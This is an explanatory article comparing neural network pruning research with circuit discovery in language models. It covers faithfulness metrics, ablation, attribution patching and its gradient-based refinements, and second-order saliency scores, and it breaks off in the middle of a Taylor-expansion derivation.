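# What neural network pruning research implies for the faithfulness of discovered circuits

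## Pruning, circuits and two meanings of faithfulness

Neural network pruning means removing weights, units or connections from a trained network while trying to preserve its performance. Engineers prune to save memory, computing time and energy, and *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) traces the research back to 1988. Circuit discovery is a newer practice within mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. Researchers propose a circuit, which is a subgraph of a model's components and connections, as the part that produces one behaviour.

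Researchers prune a network to make it smaller and look for circuits to explain it, but the two procedures are nearly the same. In both, they score the network's parts, keep the most important, remove the rest and check that what remains still gives the right answers. Pruning researchers have had more than three decades to learn when this procedure misleads. A circuit can be faithful to the model it came from in two senses, and how much of their experience applies to circuits depends first on which sense is meant.

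### Loss, gradient and magnitude

A neural network computes its output from its input through layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, which training sets and which stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input.

The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are over a set of data. For a language model, it is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight or activation, that give how fast the loss would change if that number changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights in many small steps that reduce the loss. A slope describes only the effect of small changes from the current value, so it can be a poor guide to what happens when a weight or activation is set to zero.

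Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, without using the gradient. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, applied it to AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights. They removed every weight whose magnitude was below a threshold, trained the remaining weights further, and repeated the two steps until 6.7 million weights were left, with no loss of accuracy. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, describe pruning in general as turning a network with weights W into one with weights M ⊙ W′. The mask M contains a one for each weight kept and a zero for each weight removed, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. W′ may differ from W because the remaining weights can change during further training.

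### A transformer as a graph

Most recent circuit research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP blocks read from this stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads move information between token positions, while MLP blocks, which are small conventional networks, process each position separately.

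Because every component adds to the same stream, each one receives the sum of everything earlier components wrote. This gives a natural graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output reaches another's input. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, with twelve heads and one block in each layer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in its graph. The number is so large because each head has three inputs, each with its own incoming edges. The query and key together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them.

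The standard example in this field is indirect object identification. A prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model computes for a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities, so a positive difference means the model favors the right name. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time.

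The circuit they proposed has 26 heads. It finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use that signal to direct the attention of a final group, the name mover heads, away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Two other groups fit this procedure less well. Negative name mover heads make the correct answer less likely, and backup name mover heads copy the name only when the regular name movers are missing.

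### Score, rank, cut, test

Ablation tests whether a head matters by replacing its activation and observing how the output changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average activation as a constant. They instead used the head's average activation over prompts with three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name is present but not which one.

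The substitute can also come from a single altered prompt (activation patching). Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Researchers run the model on the altered prompt and store its activations, then run it on the original prompt with one part's activation replaced by the stored one. The change in the logit difference is that part's importance score. Doing this for every edge takes tens of thousands of runs, so many researchers use the gradient to estimate all the scores together (attribution patching). Pruning researchers used a similar shortcut in 1988 to estimate the "relevance" of units.

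Once the parts of a network have scores, both pruning and circuit discovery rank them, remove those below a cutoff and test what remains. Blalock and colleagues found that nearly all the pruning methods in their survey of 81 papers derive from one algorithm of this form, with further training after each cut. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the circuit version, which averages each edge's score over a set of prompts and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally 80% or more. One variant, ACDC, removes edges step by step and measures as it goes.

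The test itself is a modified run of the full model. Let i be 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for an edge outside it. Hanna and colleagues then set the input of each component to the sum, over all its incoming edges, of

i · z + (1 − i) · z′

where z is the sending component's output in the current run and z′ its output on the altered prompt. If every i is 1, this is the ordinary model on the original prompt. If every i is 0, it is the ordinary model on the altered one. In between, z is not what the sending component would have produced in the intact model, since that component may itself have received altered input.

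### The faithfulness score

The usual score comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure, such as the average logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every part ablated. Suppose the full model reaches 4.0, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 3.6. Then f = 3.6 / 4.0 = 0.9, so the circuit recovers 90% of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues instead reported the difference between the full model's score and the circuit's. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, which they described as 87% of the model's performance.

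The faithfulness score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the substitute activations come from a prompt with the two names exchanged, and the empty circuit favours "John" by 4.0. The score of a circuit at 3.6 then rises to (3.6 + 4.0) / (4.0 + 4.0) = 0.95, although the circuit is no better. Changing the kind of ablation can also change m(C). Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, re-tested the indirect object circuit under several choices and found that some pushed its faithfulness above 100% or below 0%. Averages can also mislead. A circuit that scores 1.2 on half the prompts and 6.0 on the other half has a mean of 3.6, though it matches the model on neither half.

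The value of f can fall below 0 if the circuit does worse than the empty one, and it can exceed 1 if the circuit does better than the full model. For example, the negative name movers lower the logit difference, so a circuit that omits them might reach, say, 4.4 where the full model reaches 4.0, which makes f 1.1.

Whether a score of 1.1 is good depends on the goal. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help performance and for finding every part that has an effect, including harmful ones. They therefore use two measures. The circuit performance ratio is the area under f across a range of circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between f and 1, and zero is best. An f of 1.1 instead of 1 improves the ratio but worsens the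 distance. The distance is the better measure for explaining the model, but it too is computed only from outputs.

### The same answer by another route

A circuit has output faithfulness if, on its own, it reproduces the full model's output on the chosen inputs. It has mechanistic faithfulness if it reaches that output by the same internal computation as the full model. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) makes a comparison to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list, so the algorithm that ran cannot be identified from the list alone.

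Olah studied transcoders, which are trained substitutes for a model's layers. In the toy case, the original layer only computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the transcoder's training data, the transcoder learned a feature, absent from the original layer, that detected this point and produced its memorised answer.

Unlike a transcoder, a circuit reuses the model's own components, but it does not necessarily preserve their computation. Ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, which changes their activations. In one pruned circuit from the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), a component that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names instead.

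The choice of prompts can also hide a difference in how the circuit and the model reach their answers. If the person receiving the gift always comes first in the test sentences, a circuit that copies the first name and a model that discards the repeated name will agree on every prompt, and f will be close to 1. Their answers would differ only on prompts that name the giver first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to".

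### Completeness and minimality

A circuit is complete if it contains every part that the full model uses for the behaviour, including backups. Wang and colleagues explain why completeness needs its own test with the example of a model that contains two identical sub-circuits, A and B, and answers correctly if either works. A alone passes the faithfulness test perfectly, but someone who knew only about A would wrongly expect the model to fail without it.

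Their remedy is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and compare them again. For every set K of parts in the circuit, the gap

|m(C without K) − m(G without K)|

should be small. Take A as the circuit and remove all of it. The circuit is now empty and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 4.0, so the gap is as large as it could be. In practice nobody can try every K, since 26 heads already have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps for their circuit, but a search for damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its output was closer to the model's than that of the fuller circuit (a gap of 0.1 against 0.46), although random removals showed it to be less complete.

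A check that takes less compute is to run the complement, the model with the circuit removed, and see whether it still performs the task. Marks and colleagues do this, as do Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. In the example above, the complement of A still contains B and performs the task easily, which shows that the circuit left B out. But if A and B both depend on one earlier head, and the circuit includes that head, the complement fails whether or not the circuit includes B, so the check can't detect that B is missing.

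Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contain only what the task needs. Without it, the full model would count as a perfect circuit. A part can look useless because another part can do the same job, so for each part, Wang and colleagues searched for a set of other parts whose removal makes it matter. In that test, removing any component of their circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

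### What compression needs and what explanation needs

Output faithfulness is enough for compression. The pruned network replaces the original, so its users depend only on its behaviour and lose nothing if it classifies images by a different mechanism. Blalock and colleagues note that pruned networks are sometimes more accurate than the originals. That is an advantage in compression, but in a circuit it means the explanation doesn't match the network it is meant to explain.

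The full model stays in use after a researcher extracts a circuit from it, and the circuit is useful only for what it reveals about that model. Wang and colleagues hope that understanding mechanisms will help people predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and find and fix errors. A circuit that produces the right outputs through the wrong mechanism helps with neither task. Someone relying on the first-name circuit would predict failures that the model does not have, and someone who disabled an incomplete circuit to switch off a behaviour could find that a backup mechanism still produces it.

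### Where the comparison with pruning is imperfect

Pruning usually deletes weights for every input, while circuit discovery usually keeps the weights and replaces activations. When Conmy and colleagues (2023) adapted a pruning method as a baseline for ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, they replaced its zeros with activations from altered prompts, noting that zeros are useful for making networks efficient but less common in interpretability. Yu and colleagues think this is a mistake because replacement activations can still carry traces of the original input. They found that published circuits that do well under patching drop to near-random accuracy when everything outside them is removed. This finding is serious, but a circuit can fail under zeros either because it lacks part of the mechanism or only because it lacks a constant that later components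 expect, and accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. The fields also overlap, since structured pruning removes whole attention heads and Yu and colleagues' own method searches for weights and edges together.

Pruning usually tries to preserve performance on everything the network was trained to do, while a circuit only has to preserve performance on one task. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of performance on a single task. More subnetworks can probably pass such a narrow test by computing the answer differently from the full network, which would make the problem worse for circuits than for pruned networks.

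Retraining is the difference between pruning and circuit discovery that most limits what circuit research can borrow from pruning results. Han and colleagues could remove about half of AlexNet's connections without losing accuracy when they didn't retrain, and roughly eight-ninths when they did. Retraining lets the surviving weights compensate for the removed ones, so it can repair the damage done by a bad importance score, but it can also move the network further from its original computation. Circuit discovery has no such repair step. Good accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a score found the parts the original network relied on, and the pruning experiments most relevant to circuits are those that measure the damage before any retraining.

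## First-order scores, from unit relevance to attribution patching

The most direct way to score the importance of a part of a network is to remove it and measure the change in error. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, called this change the relevance of a unit (a single artificial neuron). They wanted to use it to trim unneeded units and to understand a network's behaviour as a small set of rules. But measuring relevance takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they developed an estimate that covers all the units at once. Apart from the choice of baseline, this estimate is the same as the attribution patching score that circuit researchers use today.

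### A gate on every unit

Large outgoing weights are a poor sign of relevance, as Mozer and Smolensky point out. Their effects can cancel, or they can feed units near saturation, meaning units so strongly on or off that more input barely changes them. They instead gave each unit a coefficient α that multiplies its output. If the unit's activation is a, later units receive αa. With α = 1 the network is unchanged, and with α = 0 the unit has no influence, so its relevance is

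ρ = E(α = 0) − E(α = 1)

where E is the network's error on the training data. To avoid computing E(α = 0) for every unit, they assumed that the error follows a straight line between the two settings and used its slope at α = 1:

ρ ≈ −∂E/∂α

The minus sign is there because removal lowers α by one. To find the slope, write g = αa for the gated output. By the chain rule, ∂E/∂α = ∂E/∂g × a. At α = 1 the gated output equals the activation, which gives

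ρ ≈ −a × ∂E/∂a

The estimated increase in error from removing a unit is its activation times the gradient of the error with respect to that activation, with the sign reversed. If the activation is 2 and the error falls by 0.3 for each increase of 1 in the activation, the estimate is 0.6. Computing it doesn't require changing the gate, because one backward pass, the same computation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient for every unit.

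### Replacing zero with another activation

For a part with activation z on the original prompt and z′ on the altered one, attribution patching estimates the effect of the swap on a measure L as

(z′ − z) × ∂L/∂z

If z′ is zero, this becomes −z × ∂L/∂z, which is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance. The general case has a gate too. The mixture used to test circuits, i · z + (1 − i) · z′, has the derivative (z − z′) × ∂L/∂z with respect to i, and reversing the sign gives the attribution score. (When the activation is a list of numbers, each difference multiplies its own slope and the products are summed.)

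Changing the baseline changes the displacement but leaves the slope the same. A head with a large but identical activation on both prompts therefore scores zero under patching but may score highly against a zero baseline. The slope can mislead in the same ways in both cases.

Circuit researchers have acknowledged these origins in pruning. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) credits the first-order expansion partly to earlier pruning papers, and *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (PIE; Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) traces edge scoring back to Mozer and Smolensky.

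### Flat gradients in 1988

Mozer and Smolensky first tried the estimate on a network with four inputs, one of which was enough to determine the right answer. Two of the others were partly correlated with the answer, and the network had learned sizeable weights for them. True relevance was 5.36 for the needed input and close to zero for the rest. The estimate was 0.46 for the needed input and between −0.03 and 0.01 for the others. The estimate identified the right input but understated its relevance by a factor of more than ten.

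Saturation is a likely reason. Suppose an output unit computes tanh(3α), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, and the target is 1. At α = 1 the output is 0.995. Removing the input (α = 0) drops the output to 0, so the error |target − output| rises by 0.995. But the curve is nearly flat at α = 1, so a linear estimate from the slope there gives a rise of only 0.03.

The choice of error function can shrink the gradient further. The slope of a squared error, (target − output)², is proportional to the remaining error, so it approaches zero as the output nears the target. In the tanh example, squaring the error cuts the estimate from 0.03 to about 0.0003, while the true effect of removal is still about 1. The absolute error has the same slope however small the error becomes, so Mozer and Smolensky used it to compute relevance, although they trained with squared error.

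They showed the difference on a network that had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on (the rule), or when all four inputs were off (the exception). One hidden unit learned the rule and the other the exception. Over 100 training runs, absolute error gave the rule unit an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. Squared error reversed the order, with 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. The network always learned the exception last, so its error on that pattern was still relatively large and dominated the squared-error score.

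With the ranking corrected, the exception unit is removed first, and the trimmed network is right on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. Mozer and Smolensky saw this as an advantage, because a simple network that is right 95% of the time may be easier to understand than a complex one that is always right. But the trimmed network is an incomplete account of the original, because it leaves out half of the hidden units and a mechanism the original uses. A circuit search that stops at 80% or 85% of the full model's performance could also leave out a mechanism the model uses.

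Another of their experiments shows how far a trimmed network can depart from its original. The task was to sort drawings of trains into two groups using seven features, and either of two pairs of features was sufficient. The trained network used nearly all seven, because six were partly correlated with the answer. Trimming reduced the inputs to a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, while random removal would do so 9.5% of the time. But the procedure retrained the network after each removal, and the rule it found, though correct for the task, was different from the one the original network had used.

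### The same problem with KL divergence

Circuit researchers encountered the vanishing gradient again when they measured changes in output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common choice. It measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the full model's. The divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has been patched, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where the gradient is exactly zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every part a score of zero.

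This is a more extreme case of the squared-error problem, because an unpatched model matches itself exactly, while a trained network only comes close to its targets. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids the problem as Mozer and Smolensky did, by changing the measure. It uses task-specific measures such as the logit difference, which is also linear in the model's final logits, so the last step of the computation adds no curvature.

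### Feature maps and attention heads

Between these two periods, pruning researchers applied the score to larger parts of the network. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) scored feature maps, each the output of one image filter across a picture. The paper estimated the loss after removing a feature map with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope, its curvature and further terms. It kept only the slope term, which gave the score |h × ∂C/∂h|, where h is the feature map and C the loss. The curvature term was dropped mainly because it took a lot of computation.

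They take the absolute value on each example before averaging. Near the end of training, positive and negative slopes on different examples tend to cancel, so a signed average would be close to zero even for a part that matters on many examples. Ignoring the sign also helped when they measured effects exactly instead of estimating them. Removing the feature maps with the smallest absolute effect preserved more accuracy than first removing those whose absence lowered the loss. This is a reason to keep parts with negative effects, such as the negative name movers, even when performance is the only goal.

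Molchanov and colleagues also tested the estimate by removing each of the 4,224 feature maps in an image classifier, one at a time. Within layers, the rank correlation between estimated and true importance was 0.73 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). Across the whole network it was only 0.14, but rescaling the scores in each layer raised it to 0.73. Circuit discovery may have the same problem, because researchers often rank raw scores from all layers in one list. However, Molchanov and colleagues average over the positions in a feature map, and the number of positions differs between layers. Attribution patching doesn't have this step, so the mismatch between layers may be smaller there.

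Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the score to transformers. They put a mask variable on each attention head and scored the head by the average absolute slope of the loss with respect to that variable, which they note is equivalent to the score of Molchanov and colleagues. Without retraining, they could remove about 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, with no noticeable drop in performance. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) later used the same head score on a language model with 66 billion parameters.

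Michel and colleagues also tried removing heads in the order given by real single-head ablations, and the gradient order worked better. The two orders differed in more than the gradient approximation. The ablation order used the net change in translation quality or accuracy, while the gradient score summed absolute effects on the loss across examples. Chen and colleagues found something similar with transcoder features. When they kept 200 features per prompt on the indirect object task in a model with one billion parameters, gradient scores left a KL divergence of 0.85 from the original model, against 1.22 for a method based on real patching. They found that the network hardly responded to changes in single features, so the measured effects were of little use for ranking them. A score can therefore be useful for choosing a set of parts without accurately estimating what each one does.

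### Edge attribution patching

Syed and colleagues extended attribution patching from components to the edges between them and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge's score is the change in the sending component's output between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Scoring every edge for a prompt pair takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the original. EAP averages the absolute scores over many prompt pairs and keeps the k edges with the highest averages.

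They tested EAP on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand, and measured how many of the known edges it found for a given number of wrong ones. ACDC did better on one task when it used KL divergence, but EAP did better on the other two. This was surprising because ACDC measures effects that EAP only estimates.

The estimates themselves were poor. They compared EAP's scores with the true effects of patching each edge on one task, completing the documentation of a Python function, and found an R² of 0.27, meaning that a straight-line fit explained 27% of the variation. The line had a slope of 0.53, and they concluded from this that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But any noisy estimate would produce a flattened line like this, with or without a general tendency to exaggerate. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so a slope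 of 0.53 means that the estimates and the true effects are about equally spread out.

However, attribution patching clearly overestimated the effects of some edges. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of one outlying edge from its original value to its altered one, the logit difference rose steeply and then levelled off, so the initial slope predicted a much larger change than occurred. A curve that starts flat leads to an underestimate instead, so no single rescaling can correct both errors.

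The ranking can still be useful despite errors of this size because most edges have almost no effect. A score only has to place a few influential edges above thousands of negligible ones, and mistakes within either group do little harm. On the indirect object task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues also got better results by running ACDC on the subgraph that EAP had selected, so that exact measurements could correct EAP's approximate selection.

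But a circuit can contain most of the known components and still have low output faithfulness, because a few missing connections can disable it. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found indirect object circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, the corresponding circuit reached 51%.

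### Averaging gradients along a path

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, addresses the flat-gradient problem by taking the slope at several points instead of one. The method blends the token embeddings (the numbers that represent the input text) of the two prompts in m steps and averages the gradients:

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂v

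Here u is the sending component and v is the input to the receiving component. The embeddings of the original and altered prompts are x and x′, and k runs from 1 to m. With m = 1, the method is ordinary EAP. In the tanh example, averaging the slopes at five equally spaced points raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.70, compared with the true value of 0.995. KL divergence also becomes usable, because its slope is no longer zero on the blended inputs.

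When only one quantity changes, the average slope times the distance approaches the exact change as the number of steps grows. EAP-IG doesn't have this guarantee for an edge, because blending the prompts changes every activation in the model at once, while patching an edge changes only one.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, using five steps for EAP-IG. EAP-IG's circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than EAP's on Greater-Than at small sizes, and at least 0.2 more faithful at every size when the task was to name the country of a given capital. EAP failed most on subject–verb agreement, where its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. It had scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and little else works without that edge. EAP-IG showed no similar gain on indirect object identification. With the logit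 difference as the measure, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 on that task, while circuits built from real patching effects quickly passed 0.8.

It is less clear why EAP-IG improves on EAP. Its scores correlated more strongly with true patching effects than EAP's did, with a correlation above 0.8 on every task. But its average error was not consistently lower, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately. It agreed better with real patching only among roughly the top 50 edges. A simpler method that averages the gradients on the two prompts, with no steps in between, did about as well on every task except subject–verb agreement. Most of the benefit may therefore come from no longer relying on the original prompt alone, rather than from computing the integral accurately.

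*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that EAP-IG has the best average performance on the MIB benchmark, but also cites evidence that gradient-based scores vary widely from one input to another. *EAP-GP* (2025) points out that EAP-IG's straight path between prompts can run through flat regions, and tries to avoid them by choosing a path that depends on the model.

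### Two repairs in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues look for the important parts of models that have too many parts to patch one by one. A 70-billion-parameter model, for example, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. They use attribution patching to produce a shortlist, then actually patch each item on it. This removes false positives, which are parts that scored highly but have little effect. It can't recover false negatives, which are important parts that scored too low to be shortlisted, so their method, AtP*, is designed to reduce those.

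The first repair deals with saturated attention. An attention head uses a softmax to turn the match between its queries and keys into positive weights that sum to 1. If nearly all the weight is on one token, a small change to a query or key barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though the full swap might move the head's attention to another token. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the swapped query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On a factual-recall prompt in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, this repair accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives among attention parts.

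The second repair, GradDrop, deals with effects that nearly cancel. A part can make the correct answer more likely directly but less likely through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is almost zero. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In at least some of the passes, the effects no longer cancel. Among the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected in one experiment, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as this explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so some other form of cancellation must have hidden it.

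Kramár and colleagues measured the gain by counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the parts with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, and AtP* improved on it. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations differ between prompts. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that setting. They studied rankings and did not test how close the estimated effects were to the true ones.

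### Accuracy in larger models

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and task. The rankings were more accurate. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, attribution patching placed 19 of the 20 most important heads in its own top 20. The remaining head, which belongs to the known circuit, ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution because the gradient understated its effect by a factor of 4.4, so a circuit limited to the top 20 heads by attribution would have omitted it.

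Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the response of later layers rather than the part being patched, and propose a correction that uses curvature. They also argue that local repairs such as those in AtP* cannot be enough, because local curvature in MLP neurons barely correlated with the curvature of the whole network. This is a good reason to expect errors to remain after the attention repair. It doesn't show that the repair fails, because they left AtP* out of their comparison and AtP* recomputes the attention step exactly instead of estimating its curvature.

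Attribution patching's reliability in one model is also weak evidence that it will be reliable in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching's estimates with the true effects in two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one, the correlation was 0.946. In the other, changing a direction in the instruction had the largest predicted positive effect of any change tested, but the true effect was negative.

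Even an exact score measures only what happens when one part changes and the rest of the network stays intact. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which uses a small number of real patches to correct the remaining estimates, states that low error on individual effects does not imply a faithful circuit. Hanna and colleagues found an example of this on a task that asks for the category a word belongs to, such as "gems" for "diamonds". At 2,000 edges, circuits built from real patching effects were less faithful than one built from EAP-IG's estimates. They caution that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored better because it omitted important heads that work against the correct answer.

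## Second-order scores for a single part

A first-order score assumes that the effect grows linearly as a part is removed. The simplest way to account for curvature is to add a second-derivative term, calculated at the starting point. Pruning researchers added this term in 1989, a year after Mozer and Smolensky published their relevance estimate, and circuit researchers used the same term in 2026 to correct attribution patching.

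### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a weight as the increase in training error that deleting it would cause. Deleting every weight in turn to measure this would take too long, so they predicted it with a Taylor series. If each weight uᵢ changes by δuᵢ, the error E changes by

δE = Σᵢ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ + higher-order terms

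Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight i. The numbers hᵢⱼ make up the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the error. A diagonal entry hᵢᵢ describes how the slope for weight i changes as that weight changes, and an off-diagonal entry hᵢⱼ describes how it changes as weight j changes. For a network with 2,600 weights, the table has about 6.5 million entries.

Three approximations make the problem manageable. The diagonal approximation assumes that deleting several weights raises the error by the sum of their separate effects, which removes the terms for pairs. The extremal approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where every slope gᵢ is zero. The quadratic approximation assumes that the error is close to a parabola, so the higher-order terms are negligible. Only ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² is left. Deleting weight k means changing it by −uₖ, so its saliency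 is

sₖ = hₖₖ uₖ² / 2

A weight of 2 with curvature 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with curvature 4 has a saliency of 0.5. Optimal Brain Damage would therefore delete the larger weight first, whereas magnitude pruning would start with the smaller one. Le Cun and colleagues computed the diagonal entries with a backward pass much like the one for the gradient, which requires a similar amount of computation.

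At a minimum of the error, no diagonal entry of the Hessian is negative, so the formula never predicts that deleting a part will reduce the error. It therefore cannot represent parts like the negative name movers, the heads whose removal raises the logit difference.

### Predicted and actual damage

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognized handwritten digits. It had 2,578 adjustable parameters, many of them shared among its roughly 100,000 connections. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Deleting them at random raised the error so much that the curve did not fit on the same plot.

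They also compared the actual error with the prediction, which is the sum of the deleted parameters' saliencies. The two agreed well for about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters, after which the actual error rose faster. They gave two reasons, which the experiment did not separate. Interactions between pairs of deleted parameters matter more as deletions accumulate (800 deleted parameters form about 320,000 pairs), and later deletions involve larger parameters, for which the parabola is a poorer fit.

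With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no loss of performance. The scores had predicted the damage correctly for just over half that many deletions, so the network could still look intact well past that point.

### A layer that seemed expendable

Le Cun and colleagues also used saliency to guide the redesign of a network by hand. They charted the saliencies of an earlier digit network with 10,000 parameters, found large groups of parameters that looked expendable, and cut out the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. They do not say whether they retrained it after the cut.

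The cut did serious damage as measured by squared error, but none as measured by classification. The two can disagree because squared error depends on how far each output is from its target, while classification depends only on which output is largest. Circuit researchers face the same choice of measure. A circuit that ranks "Mary" above "John" on every prompt has perfect accuracy, even if its average logit difference is half the full model's. The classification result also doesn't show how the answers are computed, since the network reached them without a layer it had previously used.

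### Where the gradient vanishes and where it does not

Multiplying a unit's output by α has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by α. The extremal approximation assumes that the network is at a minimum of the training loss, where a small change to the weights leaves the average loss unchanged to first order. If relevance is the average slope of that loss with respect to α, it is therefore zero for every unit, however important the unit is.

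Real networks rarely reach such a point. Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, compared 396 importance scores on five image classifiers and rarely observed zero gradients. On three of the five networks, the best score kept both terms and applied them to activations:

−a × ∂L/∂a + (a²/2) × ∂²L/∂a²

Two later pruning methods, *WoodFisher* (2020) and *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), also have versions that restore the gradient term, the latter for language models.

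Even at an exact minimum, the slopes cancel only on average across examples, so the absolute values that Molchanov and colleagues used still carry information. They also compared Optimal Brain Damage scores with the true effects of removing single feature maps. Within layers, the rank correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.73 for their first-order score. Across the whole network without rescaling, it was 0.65, compared with 0.14, so using curvature made scores from different layers easier to compare.

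Circuit discovery has further reasons to keep the gradient. Researchers use a small set of chosen prompts, on which the slopes need not cancel. They usually measure a logit difference, which training did not bring to a minimum. They also replace an activation with its value on another prompt rather than scaling it towards zero. The gradient is therefore usually the leading term, and curvature is a correction to it. The exception is KL divergence, for which the extremal approximation holds exactly, so curvature is the first informative term.

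### The curvature term in attribution patching

Zhang and Wang apply the Taylor series to a single patch. Let z be a part's activation, δ the change that the patch makes to it, and L the measured output. Then

L(z + δ) − L(z) = ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

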